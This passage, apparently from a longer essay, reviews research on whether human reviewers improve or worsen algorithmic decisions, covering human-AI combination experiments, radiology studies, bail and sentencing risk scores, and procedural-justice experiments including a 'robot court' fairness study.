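The contrast with Grove's count is smaller than it first looks, since almost half of his studies were also ties. But doctors may also have two advantages that a parole board lacks. They can examine the patient, so they are more likely to find an actual broken leg, and an X-ray may tell them within hours whether they were right. Research on parole therefore doesn't establish that a hospital's new rule will beat its doctors, nor does research on ankles establish that judges can match a risk tool.

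### Deciding what counts as right

Every study of this kind needs an outcome to check the predictions against, but many official decisions don't have one. For example, no later event shows whether a claimant met a vaguely worded test for disability benefits. Someone has to judge that, so a study would measure how often the official and the formula each agree with that judgement. If the judgement comes from a panel that shares the officials' habits, the officials will look more accurate than they are.

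The outcome a study measures may be a poor stand-in for what the institution cares about. About three-quarters of the studies that Viljoen and colleagues examined in 2021 measured offending mainly from official justice records, which omit undetected crimes and depend partly on where the police look. Studies of hiring often rely on supervisors' ratings. If supervisors rate women lower than men who do equally good work, a formula trained to predict those ratings will mark women down and appear accurate, while a recruiter who treats women fairly will appear to make more mistakes.

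Outcomes are also missing for many of the people a decision harmed. An employer sees how the applicants it hired performed, but not how the rejected ones would have performed. A court can't observe whether a defendant it jailed would have come back for trial.

The comparisons also measure only accuracy. In Sarbin's study, counsellors interviewed each student before classes began, but he evaluated the interviews only as a means of predicting grades. A student might have been glad that someone at the college asked about her plans, or felt that the college owed her the conversation. The interview would still have had no value by the study's measure if the equation predicted her grades equally well.

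## Experiments in which a person reviews an accurate system

Sarbin's counsellors made their predictions without seeing the equation's. Under mandatory review, the official sees the system's output and may correct an error, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or approve the output unchanged. To measure the net effect on accuracy, researchers need three results on the same task: how often people are right alone, how often the system is right alone, and how often people are right when they see its output and have the final say.

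### Better than whom?

In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time when working alone and 69% of the time when they saw software's verdicts before deciding. The software alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the verdicts were thus 14 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, but they still made 40 more mistakes per 1,000 reviews than the software, which a critic could cite against mandatory human review.

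Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with a system than without it, and synergy when the combination does better than either alone. The hotel experiment found augmentation but not synergy. Augmentation is the right test for a hospital that will keep its doctors anyway and is deciding whether to buy them a tool. An agency deciding whether to add a human reviewer to a working system needs to know whether the combination does better than the system alone.

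Many studies can't answer the agency's question because they don't test the system working alone. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose rare diseases with either an internet search or a search and a language model called RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, those with RaDaR were 21.44 percentage points more accurate. But without results for RaDaR alone on the same cases, nobody can tell whether the doctors made its diagnoses more or less accurate.

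### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three results. They found 106, including the one on hotel reviews, which gave them 370 effect sizes. To put tests with different scoring on one scale, they used a measure called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

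g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

On average, combinations of people and AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever party did better alone (g = −0.23), where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. The combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone (g = +0.64), which would put the average combination at about the 74th percentile of unaided people. Thomas Malone said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that "many people would have assumed the combination would be quite a bit better".

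These averages mix cases where the AI was better with cases where people were, and only the first kind matters to the critics' argument. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). When people were better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46). In classifying pictures of birds, for example, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

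Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust advice about it. People who can't recognise a fake review have little basis for judging whether the software has. If that is right, human review is most likely to reduce accuracy in exactly the cases where critics object to it.

The result supports the second step of the critics' argument, that reviewers add more errors than they remove, but results varied widely between experiments, and chance explains little of the variation. The participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. An agency's reviewers would know the benefit rules better than most people know hotel reviews. Showing people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average, which suggests that explanations alone would not solve the problem.

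### Learning when to disagree

In most of these experiments, people had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, without practice. Only 10 included any condition with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

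Where people got feedback, the combination did slightly better than the better party, with a g of 0.12. Without feedback, g was −0.17. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with zero. The contrast was sharper when people also saw explanations of the AI's output:

| What participants received | g against the better party |
| --- | --- |
| Explanations and feedback | +0.30 |
| Explanations without feedback | −0.31 |

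The estimate in the first row is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its range of plausible values also includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative and ask for experiments that vary feedback directly.

The reanalysis gives reason to doubt that losing accuracy is an unavoidable result of involving people. It is less reassuring about decisions where feedback is rare, such as parole or the refusal of a benefit. An agency could provide some feedback by mixing old claims with known answers into a reviewer's queue. But in the three studies with case-by-case data, people who had useful signals to learn from learned to follow an AI that was better than they were. A reviewer who learns to do this turns fewer correct decisions into wrong ones,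 but also has less effect on any decision.

### The power to adjust

People who use a system may also care about having the final say. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly university students in Zurich, to predict American high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from short profiles. Participants could take the estimate from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate unchanged, while others could adjust it first.

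Participants who could not change the algorithm's estimates chose to use it 66% of the time. Those who could adjust the estimates chose it 7 percentage points more often. They were also more confident in the predictions they submitted, but those predictions missed the student's true rank by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the unadjusted estimates.

The reviewers also didn't focus their adjustments on the algorithm's largest errors. They adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and changed the latter by less. They had the same nine facts about each student as the algorithm, so when a student did far better than the profile suggested, they had no visible clue like the hip cast on Grove and Meehl's professor.

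The drop in accuracy is small, and it covers adjustments to both kinds of estimate, so it isn't evidence that people are especially bad at correcting algorithms. It still creates a dilemma for anyone introducing one. Without the power to adjust, fewer people will use the algorithm, and with it they will use the algorithm less well. Which loss is bigger depends on what people do when they refuse it. Suppose they fall back on a method that misses by *E* percentiles on average. Using the experiment's figures, the two policies break even when

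0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × E = 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × E

This gives an *E* of about 23.7. If the fallback is worse than that, letting people adjust the algorithm improves predictions overall, provided that a worse fallback doesn't change how often people choose the algorithm. In the experiment, the fallback was just as good, so using the algorithm more did not improve predictions.

An employer that can order its staff to use the algorithm avoids this dilemma. It may face a similar one with the public if people accept automated decisions only when an official can change them. Sele and Chugunova measured whether the people making predictions about students were willing to use the algorithm, not whether the students would accept it.

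### Doctors with AI

In an early trial with expert reviewers, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave some doctors access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. These doctors scored little better on written cases than doctors with the usual reference sources, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group. The doctors with GPT-4 could question it however they liked, so part of the gap between their scores and the model's may have come from how they used it.

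In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays of past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to those predictions but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

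Gains in some cases and losses in others cancel out in the average. The AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical case shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance of having it at 50%, and the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% rate, she treats the AI's estimate as further evidence of disease and raises her own. But the AI's lower estimate already accounts for the shadow that worried her, so it may be a reason to lower hers.

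Agarwal and colleagues conclude that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. For one common finding, they calculate that a radiologist would be involved in 51% of cases if a missed diagnosis is harmful enough, and would work without seeing the AI's prediction in most of those. This arrangement rules out routine review, but it leaves far more to people than full automation would.

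The AI in this experiment is an image classifier published in 2019, and "accurate" means agreeing with a panel of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. Newer comparisons give a more mixed picture:

| Task | Measure | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about skin disease | Correct answers | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
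| Abdominal X-rays of children | Sick children identified | 49.7% | 81.7% | 47.6% |
| Abdominal X-rays of children | Healthy children cleared | 77.1% | 81.7% | 93% |

The first row comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six doctors answered exam-style questions, then saw a language-model assistant's answer and sources and could change their own answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The AI-alone figure is derived from the paper's counts. The assistant was right in 171 of the 215 decisions that the doctors first got wrong and in 473 of the 521 they first got right. Accepting all its answers would therefore have produced 644 correct decisions out of 736, compared with the 608 that the doctors got right after seeing them.

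The doctors kept their own correct answer in about 65% of the cases where the assistant contradicted it with a wrong one. They nearly always kept it when they judged that none of the assistant's sources supported the wrong answer, but they gave it up in 15 of 23 cases when at least one source seemed to. The numbers are small, but the result is a reason to worry about reviewers who rely on a system's stated reasons, as many officials would have to.

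The X-rays in the table concern intussusception, an emergency in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), three radiologists read the images with and without AI. With AI, they raised far fewer false alarms but still missed about half of the sick children, many more than the AI missed alone. At those rates, among 100 sick and 100 healthy children, the radiologists would make about 73 mistakes alone and 59 with the AI, while the AI alone would make about 37. Some defenders of review hope that people will catch the most serious errors. In this study, the AI's help reduced false alarms, which are less serious than missed cases, though three radiologists are too few to support a general rule.

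Choosing better reviewers isn't straightforward either. In a Singapore study of breast scans, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), trainees became more accurate with AI help, while consultants showed no significant gain. But *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit, so a hospital would have to test its own staff to find out.

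AI could also change how much reading radiologists do. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, includes a randomised trial of breast screening in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 5.1 in the other group, while the reading workload fell by 44.3%. Because a person still looked at every scan, the trial supports using AI to allocate radiologists' attention but does not support removing them.

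### What changes after two years

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show how reviewers behave once the system is part of their job. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The share of AI-flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year.

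The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. The rate of agreement fits both explanations. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none, so a patient's result could depend on who read the scan. Sunstein hopes algorithms will remove this kind of noise.

### Reviewers who must justify themselves

Defenders of review want someone to answer for each decision, and an older experiment suggests that such accountability can also reduce errors, as critics want. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), studied people using an automated aid that sometimes failed. They counted errors of omission, in which people missed a problem because the aid didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which people followed the aid despite more reliable information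 to the contrary. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer such errors.

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it, but they need other information to check it against. These participants had access to better information than the aid's advice, whereas a benefits reviewer may see only a score. Which errors she answers for also matters. If managers discipline her for approving wrong refusals but never for overturning correct ones, she has a reason to override the system too often.

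Money may not have the same effect. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance at a $120 bonus for accurate estimates, and it made no significant difference. The radiologists' mistakes seem to have come from not knowing how to combine the AI's evidence with their own, which trying harder wouldn't fix. Skitka and her colleagues found a way to make review less harmful to accuracy, but they didn't show that accountable people are more accurate than a good system working alone.

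Apart from the women in the screening trial, nobody in these experiments was having their own case decided. Agarwal and colleagues used old patient files, and the American students had taken their maths test years earlier. These patients and students could not tell a reviewer that something in the file was wrong. Yet the clinical history improved the radiologists' judgements when the AI's predictions did not, which suggests that a reviewer gains more from facts the system lacks than from a second opinion on the same facts. The housing claimant has such a fact in her mother's bank statements. To measure how much review helps in her case, researchers would have to let the reviewer talk to her.

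## Records of judges and caseworkers overriding risk scores

Courts and child-welfare agencies have records of cases in which officials saw a risk score and then decided whether to follow it. These officials often know things about a person that the score leaves out. Researchers could use the records to judge whether overrides do more good than harm, but many of the outcomes they would need are missing.

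### Outcomes nobody sees

A court never learns how a defendant it jailed before trial would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decisions they study determine which cases have an observed outcome, or "label".

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into the problem as a graduate student while advising a company on very small loans. When the software would have refused someone whom a loan officer approved, he could check whether the person repaid, but when it would have approved someone whom the officer refused, there was no loan to check. He therefore couldn't test the software where it was more lenient than the loan officers.

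Researchers can partly get round this when a court assigns cases more or less at random and some judges are stricter than others. In an invented example, two judges get 1,000 defendants each:

- The lenient judge releases 900, and 180 of them miss a court date.
- The strict judge releases 700, and 112 of them miss a court date.

Because chance decided who went to which judge, the two groups should be alike. A researcher takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record, and has an algorithm pick the 200 with the highest risk. Suppose 90 of those 200 missed court. Jailing all 200 would have left 700 people free, as under the strict judge, but 90 of those 700 would have missed court instead of 112. The algorithm was therefore better than the strict judge at choosing whom to jail, and the researcher didn't have to guess how any jailed person would have behaved.

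We can't learn anything from this comparison about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some people may have almost no chance of release, for example because they aren't eligible for bail. Old records can't show whether an algorithm would be right to release them.

### Judges compared with algorithms

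*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model, partly by using differences between judges. In one simulation, using the model to decide whom to jail reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell, and the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

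The word "crime" is a little misleading here, because Kleinberg's headline figures mainly concern missed court dates. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that judges in New York City make bail decisions by predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The result supports the critics' claim that a system can make fewer errors than judges, but because the judges decided without seeing the model's predictions, it can't show what judges would do with the system's advice.

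Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. From 2016 to early 2020, the judges received a report on each defendant with a recommendation on whether to release them and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges often overrode the recommendation, for defendants with low scores as well as high ones.

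A judge might override a recommendation only because she wants to jail fewer people in general, which isn't a mistake about anyone's risk. To set such preferences aside, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

Here M(judge) is the share of the people the judge released who then missed court or were arrested again. M(algorithm) is what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with those who had the lowest scores. If Δ is positive, the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

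The algorithm would have released some people whom judges jailed, and no one can observe how those people would have behaved. The share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all of them would have misbehaved, to 98%, if all would have behaved well. Angelova and colleagues got a more precise answer by extending the trend across judges who release different shares of defendants. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, 10% misbehave when a judge releases 80% of them, and 11% when a judge releases 90%. Extending the trend suggests that about 12% would misbehave if a judge released everyone. The study's answer is still an estimate, but other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

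On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct among people released by 2.4 percentage points. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than random choice.

This evidence from judges deciding real cases directly supports the critics' second step, that reviewers add more errors than they remove. But it also counts against banning overrides altogether, since a ban would waste the skill of the best judges. A court would struggle to identify those judges from their CVs. They had similar politics and experience to their colleagues and weren't consistently stricter or more lenient, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. To find them, the court would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out.

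### What a reviewer knows

The good and bad judges treated the facts used by the algorithm in much the same way, and overrode it about equally often. To find out what distinguished them, Angelova and colleagues built another algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions, using only the facts available to both the judges and the original algorithm. The good judges did better than the imitations of them, which suggests that they had noticed something useful that the imitations lacked. The bad judges did worse than theirs, as experts often did in the lens model research, which suggests that they were deciding inconsistently.

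In a survey, the good judges said they gave far more importance to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding on money bail, while the other judges gave far more importance to demographic facts such as race. These other judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The extra jailing had no detectable effect on misconduct.

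Extra information therefore doesn't guarantee a good override. A judge who learns that a defendant has no money can avoid setting bail he can't pay, but she may also give too much weight to his out-of-state address, as the less accurate judges did.

Reviewers can be more valuable when the score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied call workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect an agency should investigate. For a time, the software miscalculated facts about families' past contact with the agency, so some of the scores it displayed were wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

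The workers could still check the score against the correct history in the agency's data system. But the result doesn't show that their decisions protected more children. An agency may never learn what happened to a child whose case it didn't investigate, so child-welfare researchers face selective labels too.

The judges in Angelova's study used an algorithm that worked as designed, while the call workers used one that had partly broken. An agency needs to know how its staff would do in both situations. If a fault is rare, reviewers could catch most of the bad scores it produces and still cause more errors than they prevent over a year, because they also override thousands of good scores. The agency might then do better if people watched for faults and stepped in when they found one, instead of reviewing every case.

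### A trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person on a signature or require cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the scores and recommendation before deciding.

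*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it, and 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate.

The trial never let the formula decide by itself, so Ben-Michael and colleagues had to work out how it would have done. These are the cases in which the judge didn't see its recommendation:

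| | Formula recommends release | Formula recommends cash bail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge releases on a signature | 510 | 195 |
| Judge requires cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the formula disagreed in 284 cases. In 195 of them the judge was more lenient, so the court's records show whether these people misbehaved after release. In the other 89 the judge required cash bail and the formula did not, so nobody knows what these people would have done if they had been released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the formula could have had.

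Even at its best, the formula would have required cash bail from substantially more people who didn't need it, without clearly identifying more of those who would have misbehaved. For violent crime, its overall error rate was also clearly higher than the judge's.

Whether the judge or the formula is the better choice depends on how bad each kind of error is. For missed court dates, the judge is better if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the ratio only has to be 0.35, so the judge is better even if failing to stop a violent crime is up to about 2.8 times as bad as a needless demand for cash. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence favoured the formula.

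This result doesn't necessarily contradict Angelova's, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate, which tests how well each ranks defendants by risk. The Wisconsin study tested the formula's actual recommendations, including the cut-offs officials had chosen. Among the 943 cases in the table, the formula recommended cash bail for 36% and the judge required it for 25%. A formula could rank people better than a judge and still do worse overall if officials set its cut-offs too strictly, and they could correct that without having a judge review each case. Whether the Wisconsin formula would have beaten the judge with less strict cut-offs is unknown.

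The method also counts one kind of misconduct at a time. If the formula recommends cash bail because a defendant is likely to miss court, and he is not arrested for a violent crime, the recommendation counts as an error about violent crime. Only 5% of the cases led to an arrest for a new violent crime, so a strict formula was bound to score poorly by that measure.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for a rule for when the judge should defer to the formula. With new crime as the outcome, the best rule they found was to defer only when the formula flagged a risk of violence and the other two scores were also fairly high. They could be confident of only a tiny gain, about four fewer errors per 1,000 cases. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts. This result is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that could read the whole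 case file.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found that the formula had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. But there were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men it rated as risky. Advice can change who gets which decision without making decisions more accurate.

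### Scores that judges stop using

Virginia gave judges risk scores to help them sentence people convicted of felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but with no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration. In a 2019 version of the paper, they reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

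Evidence from other places is similarly modest. In 2019 Jodi Viljoen and colleagues reviewed studies of what happened after courts and other agencies adopted risk tools. Overall, the agencies used detention and other restrictive placements slightly less, but the decrease was no longer statistically significant when the reviewers excluded studies with a high risk of bias.

A legislature that adopts a risk tool because of simulations like Kleinberg's may therefore be disappointed. Kleinberg estimated what would happen if judges jailed the people the model picked. In Virginia and Wisconsin, judges were free to ignore the advice, and there was little or no measurable gain. Whether the judges deserve blame for wasting good advice, as a critic of human review would say, depends partly on why they departed from it. In Virginia, they did so partly because they didn't share the aim of the tool.

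### Mistakes and disagreements about goals

Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a defendant's risk score. According to Stevenson and Doleac, Virginia's judges were systematically lenient with young defendants anyway. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because a young person seems less to blame for what he did. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less time in prison.

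Suppose a judge releases a father despite his high risk score, and he misses his court date. She may have wrongly expected him to come back, or she may have known he probably wouldn't and released him because his children had nobody else to look after them. The record is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing whether she would have jailed him if she had believed the score. If she would have, she made a mistake about his risk; otherwise, she disagreed about what the decision was for.

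The law determines whether she was entitled to disagree. In the city that Angelova studied, bail judges may consider a fact about a defendant only if it is relevant to the risk of misconduct. A judge there who released the father for his children's sake would have gone beyond her legal task, even if many people would admire her for it. Sentencing judges may pursue several aims, so the same reasoning could be proper in their courts. This is one reason the bail studies are better evidence of mistakes than the Virginia study. Kleinberg also checked violent crime and racial disparities separately, in case judges cared more about those than about the outcome the model predicted.

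Judges may also have goals that a score ignores and that are less sympathetic than mercy, such as avoiding blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made judges 30–40% more likely to set lenient bail in borderline cases. She suggests that a mistake became less damaging to judges because they could point to the recommendation if something went wrong. People defend human review partly because it makes someone responsible for the decision, but these judges may have followed the advice because it relieved them of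 some of that responsibility.

Some overrides are hard to explain by any goal. A judge who cares about young defendants would be lenient with them whatever happened in her last case, so if she jails low-risk people after an unrelated violent crime, she seems to be overreacting. Ashesh Rambachan ran a more general test of whether accurate predictions and unusual priorities could explain New York judges' decisions. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes about risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Because this is a minimum, the other judges don't necessarily predict well.

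A judge's racial bias can be a mistake about risk, a goal the law forbids, or both. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimated that two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from the disparate impact of judges' decisions rather than from differences in defendants' risk of misconduct. This strengthens the case for constraining judges, but it doesn't by itself show that a particular algorithm would be fairer, because a model can also treat equally risky people differently, even without using race as an input. In Angelova's study, the best tenth of the judges were both fairer and more accurate than the algorithm.

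Requiring judges to follow a good risk score reduces errors if their overrides come from inconsistency or bias, but it changes the policy if the overrides serve a lawful aim that the score leaves out. If Virginia had forced its judges to follow the scores, youth would have become a reason for longer sentences. Legislators might defend that as a way to prevent crime, but they would have to justify it as a decision about punishment and couldn't rely only on the judges' prediction errors.

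## Experiments on being heard and on human versus machine judges

Court records show what a judge decided and what the defendant did next, but not whether the defendant thought the judge had listened. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1970s, usually by changing one feature of a procedure and asking people how fair it seems. These ratings can show whether people value a hearing for more than its effect on the result and whether they think a machine could hold one, but they can't establish that an agency owes a claimant a hearing.

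### Speaking too late to change anything

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research with *Procedural Justice* (1975). They compared adversarial procedures, in which each side presents its own case, with inquisitorial ones, in which the decision-maker runs the investigation. Participants in mock disputes generally thought the adversarial procedure fairer, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought people want to present their own case largely because it gives them some influence over the result. If that were the only reason, nobody would value a chance to speak that came too late to affect the result.

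In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people rate a procedure as fairer when they are heard. An experimenter set students a target for how much work to complete. Some students could give their views first, some could give them only after the experimenter had fixed the target, and the rest could not give them at all. The students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never spoke.

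If F is a group's average fairness rating, the benefit of voice splits into two parts:

F(before) − F(none) = [F(before) − F(after)] + [F(after) − F(none)]

The first bracket is roughly the value of possible influence, and the second is the value of speaking with no influence. The second was above zero, so influence doesn't explain the whole effect. This supports the first step in Mashaw's argument, that a procedure affects people whatever the result. The benefit of speaking too late can't come from a more accurate decision, because the decision has already been made.

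Later evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), researchers had people assess their own written work and promised them different amounts of influence over its evaluation. Participants who appreciated the chance to give their opinion also tended to see the process as just. But this is a correlation between two opinions held by the same person, and someone in a good mood may have rated both highly.

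The finding is also convenient for an agency that doesn't intend to change its decisions. Suppose the housing claimant explains about her mother's savings to a sympathetic official who has no power to reverse the refusal. If she feels that the agency treated her fairly, she may not appeal, and so lose a benefit she would have won. Robert MacCoun discusses this danger in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), where he calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword. People's satisfaction with a hearing therefore isn't evidence that the hearing could have changed the decision.

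### Whether fair treatment changes behaviour

Tom Tyler's theory is that people who are treated fairly come to see the authorities as legitimate, and then obey the law more. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and spoke to about half of them again a year later. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported committing fewer minor offences, such as speeding and littering. Residents who had dealt with the police or courts between the interviews tended to think better of them if they felt they had been treated fairly.

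The second interview helps show which came first, but it can't rule out other explanations. Law-abiding people may get politer treatment and also think better of the police. Tyler also relied on people to report their own offences. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep, reviewing this research in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), concluded that nobody had established that fair treatment causes people to obey the law.

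Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues report a randomized police trial in Queensland, Australia, in *Procedural Justice, Routine Encounters and Citizen Perceptions of Police* (2012). In half of 60 roadside operations, officers breath-tested drivers as usual. In the other half, they followed a script for explaining the test, inviting drivers' views and treating them with respect. Drivers who got the script rated the police as fairer, and more of them said the stop had changed their views on drink-driving. However, only about 13% of drivers returned the questionnaire, and it couldn't show whether they drank less before driving.

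Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford ran a similar trial with Scottish traffic police, but they report in *Enhancing Public Trust and Police Legitimacy During Road Traffic Encounters* (2015) that drivers' trust and satisfaction fell compared with places where officers carried on as usual. They later attributed this partly to how the police force introduced the trial, which left officers feeling that their managers had treated them unfairly. Ordering staff to ask for people's views may not make those people feel heard.

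The best evidence on behaviour comes from *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), in which David Weisburd and colleagues studied 120 high-crime areas in three American cities. Where officers had received intensive training in fair treatment, they made fewer arrests and recorded crime was 14% lower than in the comparison areas. But residents' views of police legitimacy barely differed. The training seems to have worked, though perhaps not for the reason Tyler proposed. It also covered much more than letting people speak, so a benefits agency can't infer from this result what a hearing alone would achieve.

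### A hearing before a robot judge

To find out whether people want a hearing or a human judge, researchers have to vary the two separately. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) did this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, using short stories about John Smith, who seeks a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a light sentence for manslaughter, and always loses. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decides, whether John gets a hearing, and whether other people can follow the reasoning behind the decision. When the algorithm holds a hearing, John speaks to a computer that transcribes his words, and the algorithm assesses his credibility and emotions.

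In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans each read one version and rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7. The average rating was 0.47 points lower when an algorithm decided. A hearing added about 0.3 points, and so did reasoning that people could follow. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in how much people minded an algorithm between the camera case, which depends on whether the lens has a smudge, and the manslaughter case, which involves blame and ten more years in prison. They had expected that people might mind it less in the camera case.

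They repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. The gap between human and algorithm was 0.58 points this time, while a hearing and understandable reasoning again added about 0.3 each. An algorithm that offered both therefore seemed about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. That is a low standard for the human judge, who would still be well ahead if she offered both as well. A hearing by itself did not close the gap, as these averages, calculated from the paper's regression results, show:

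| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

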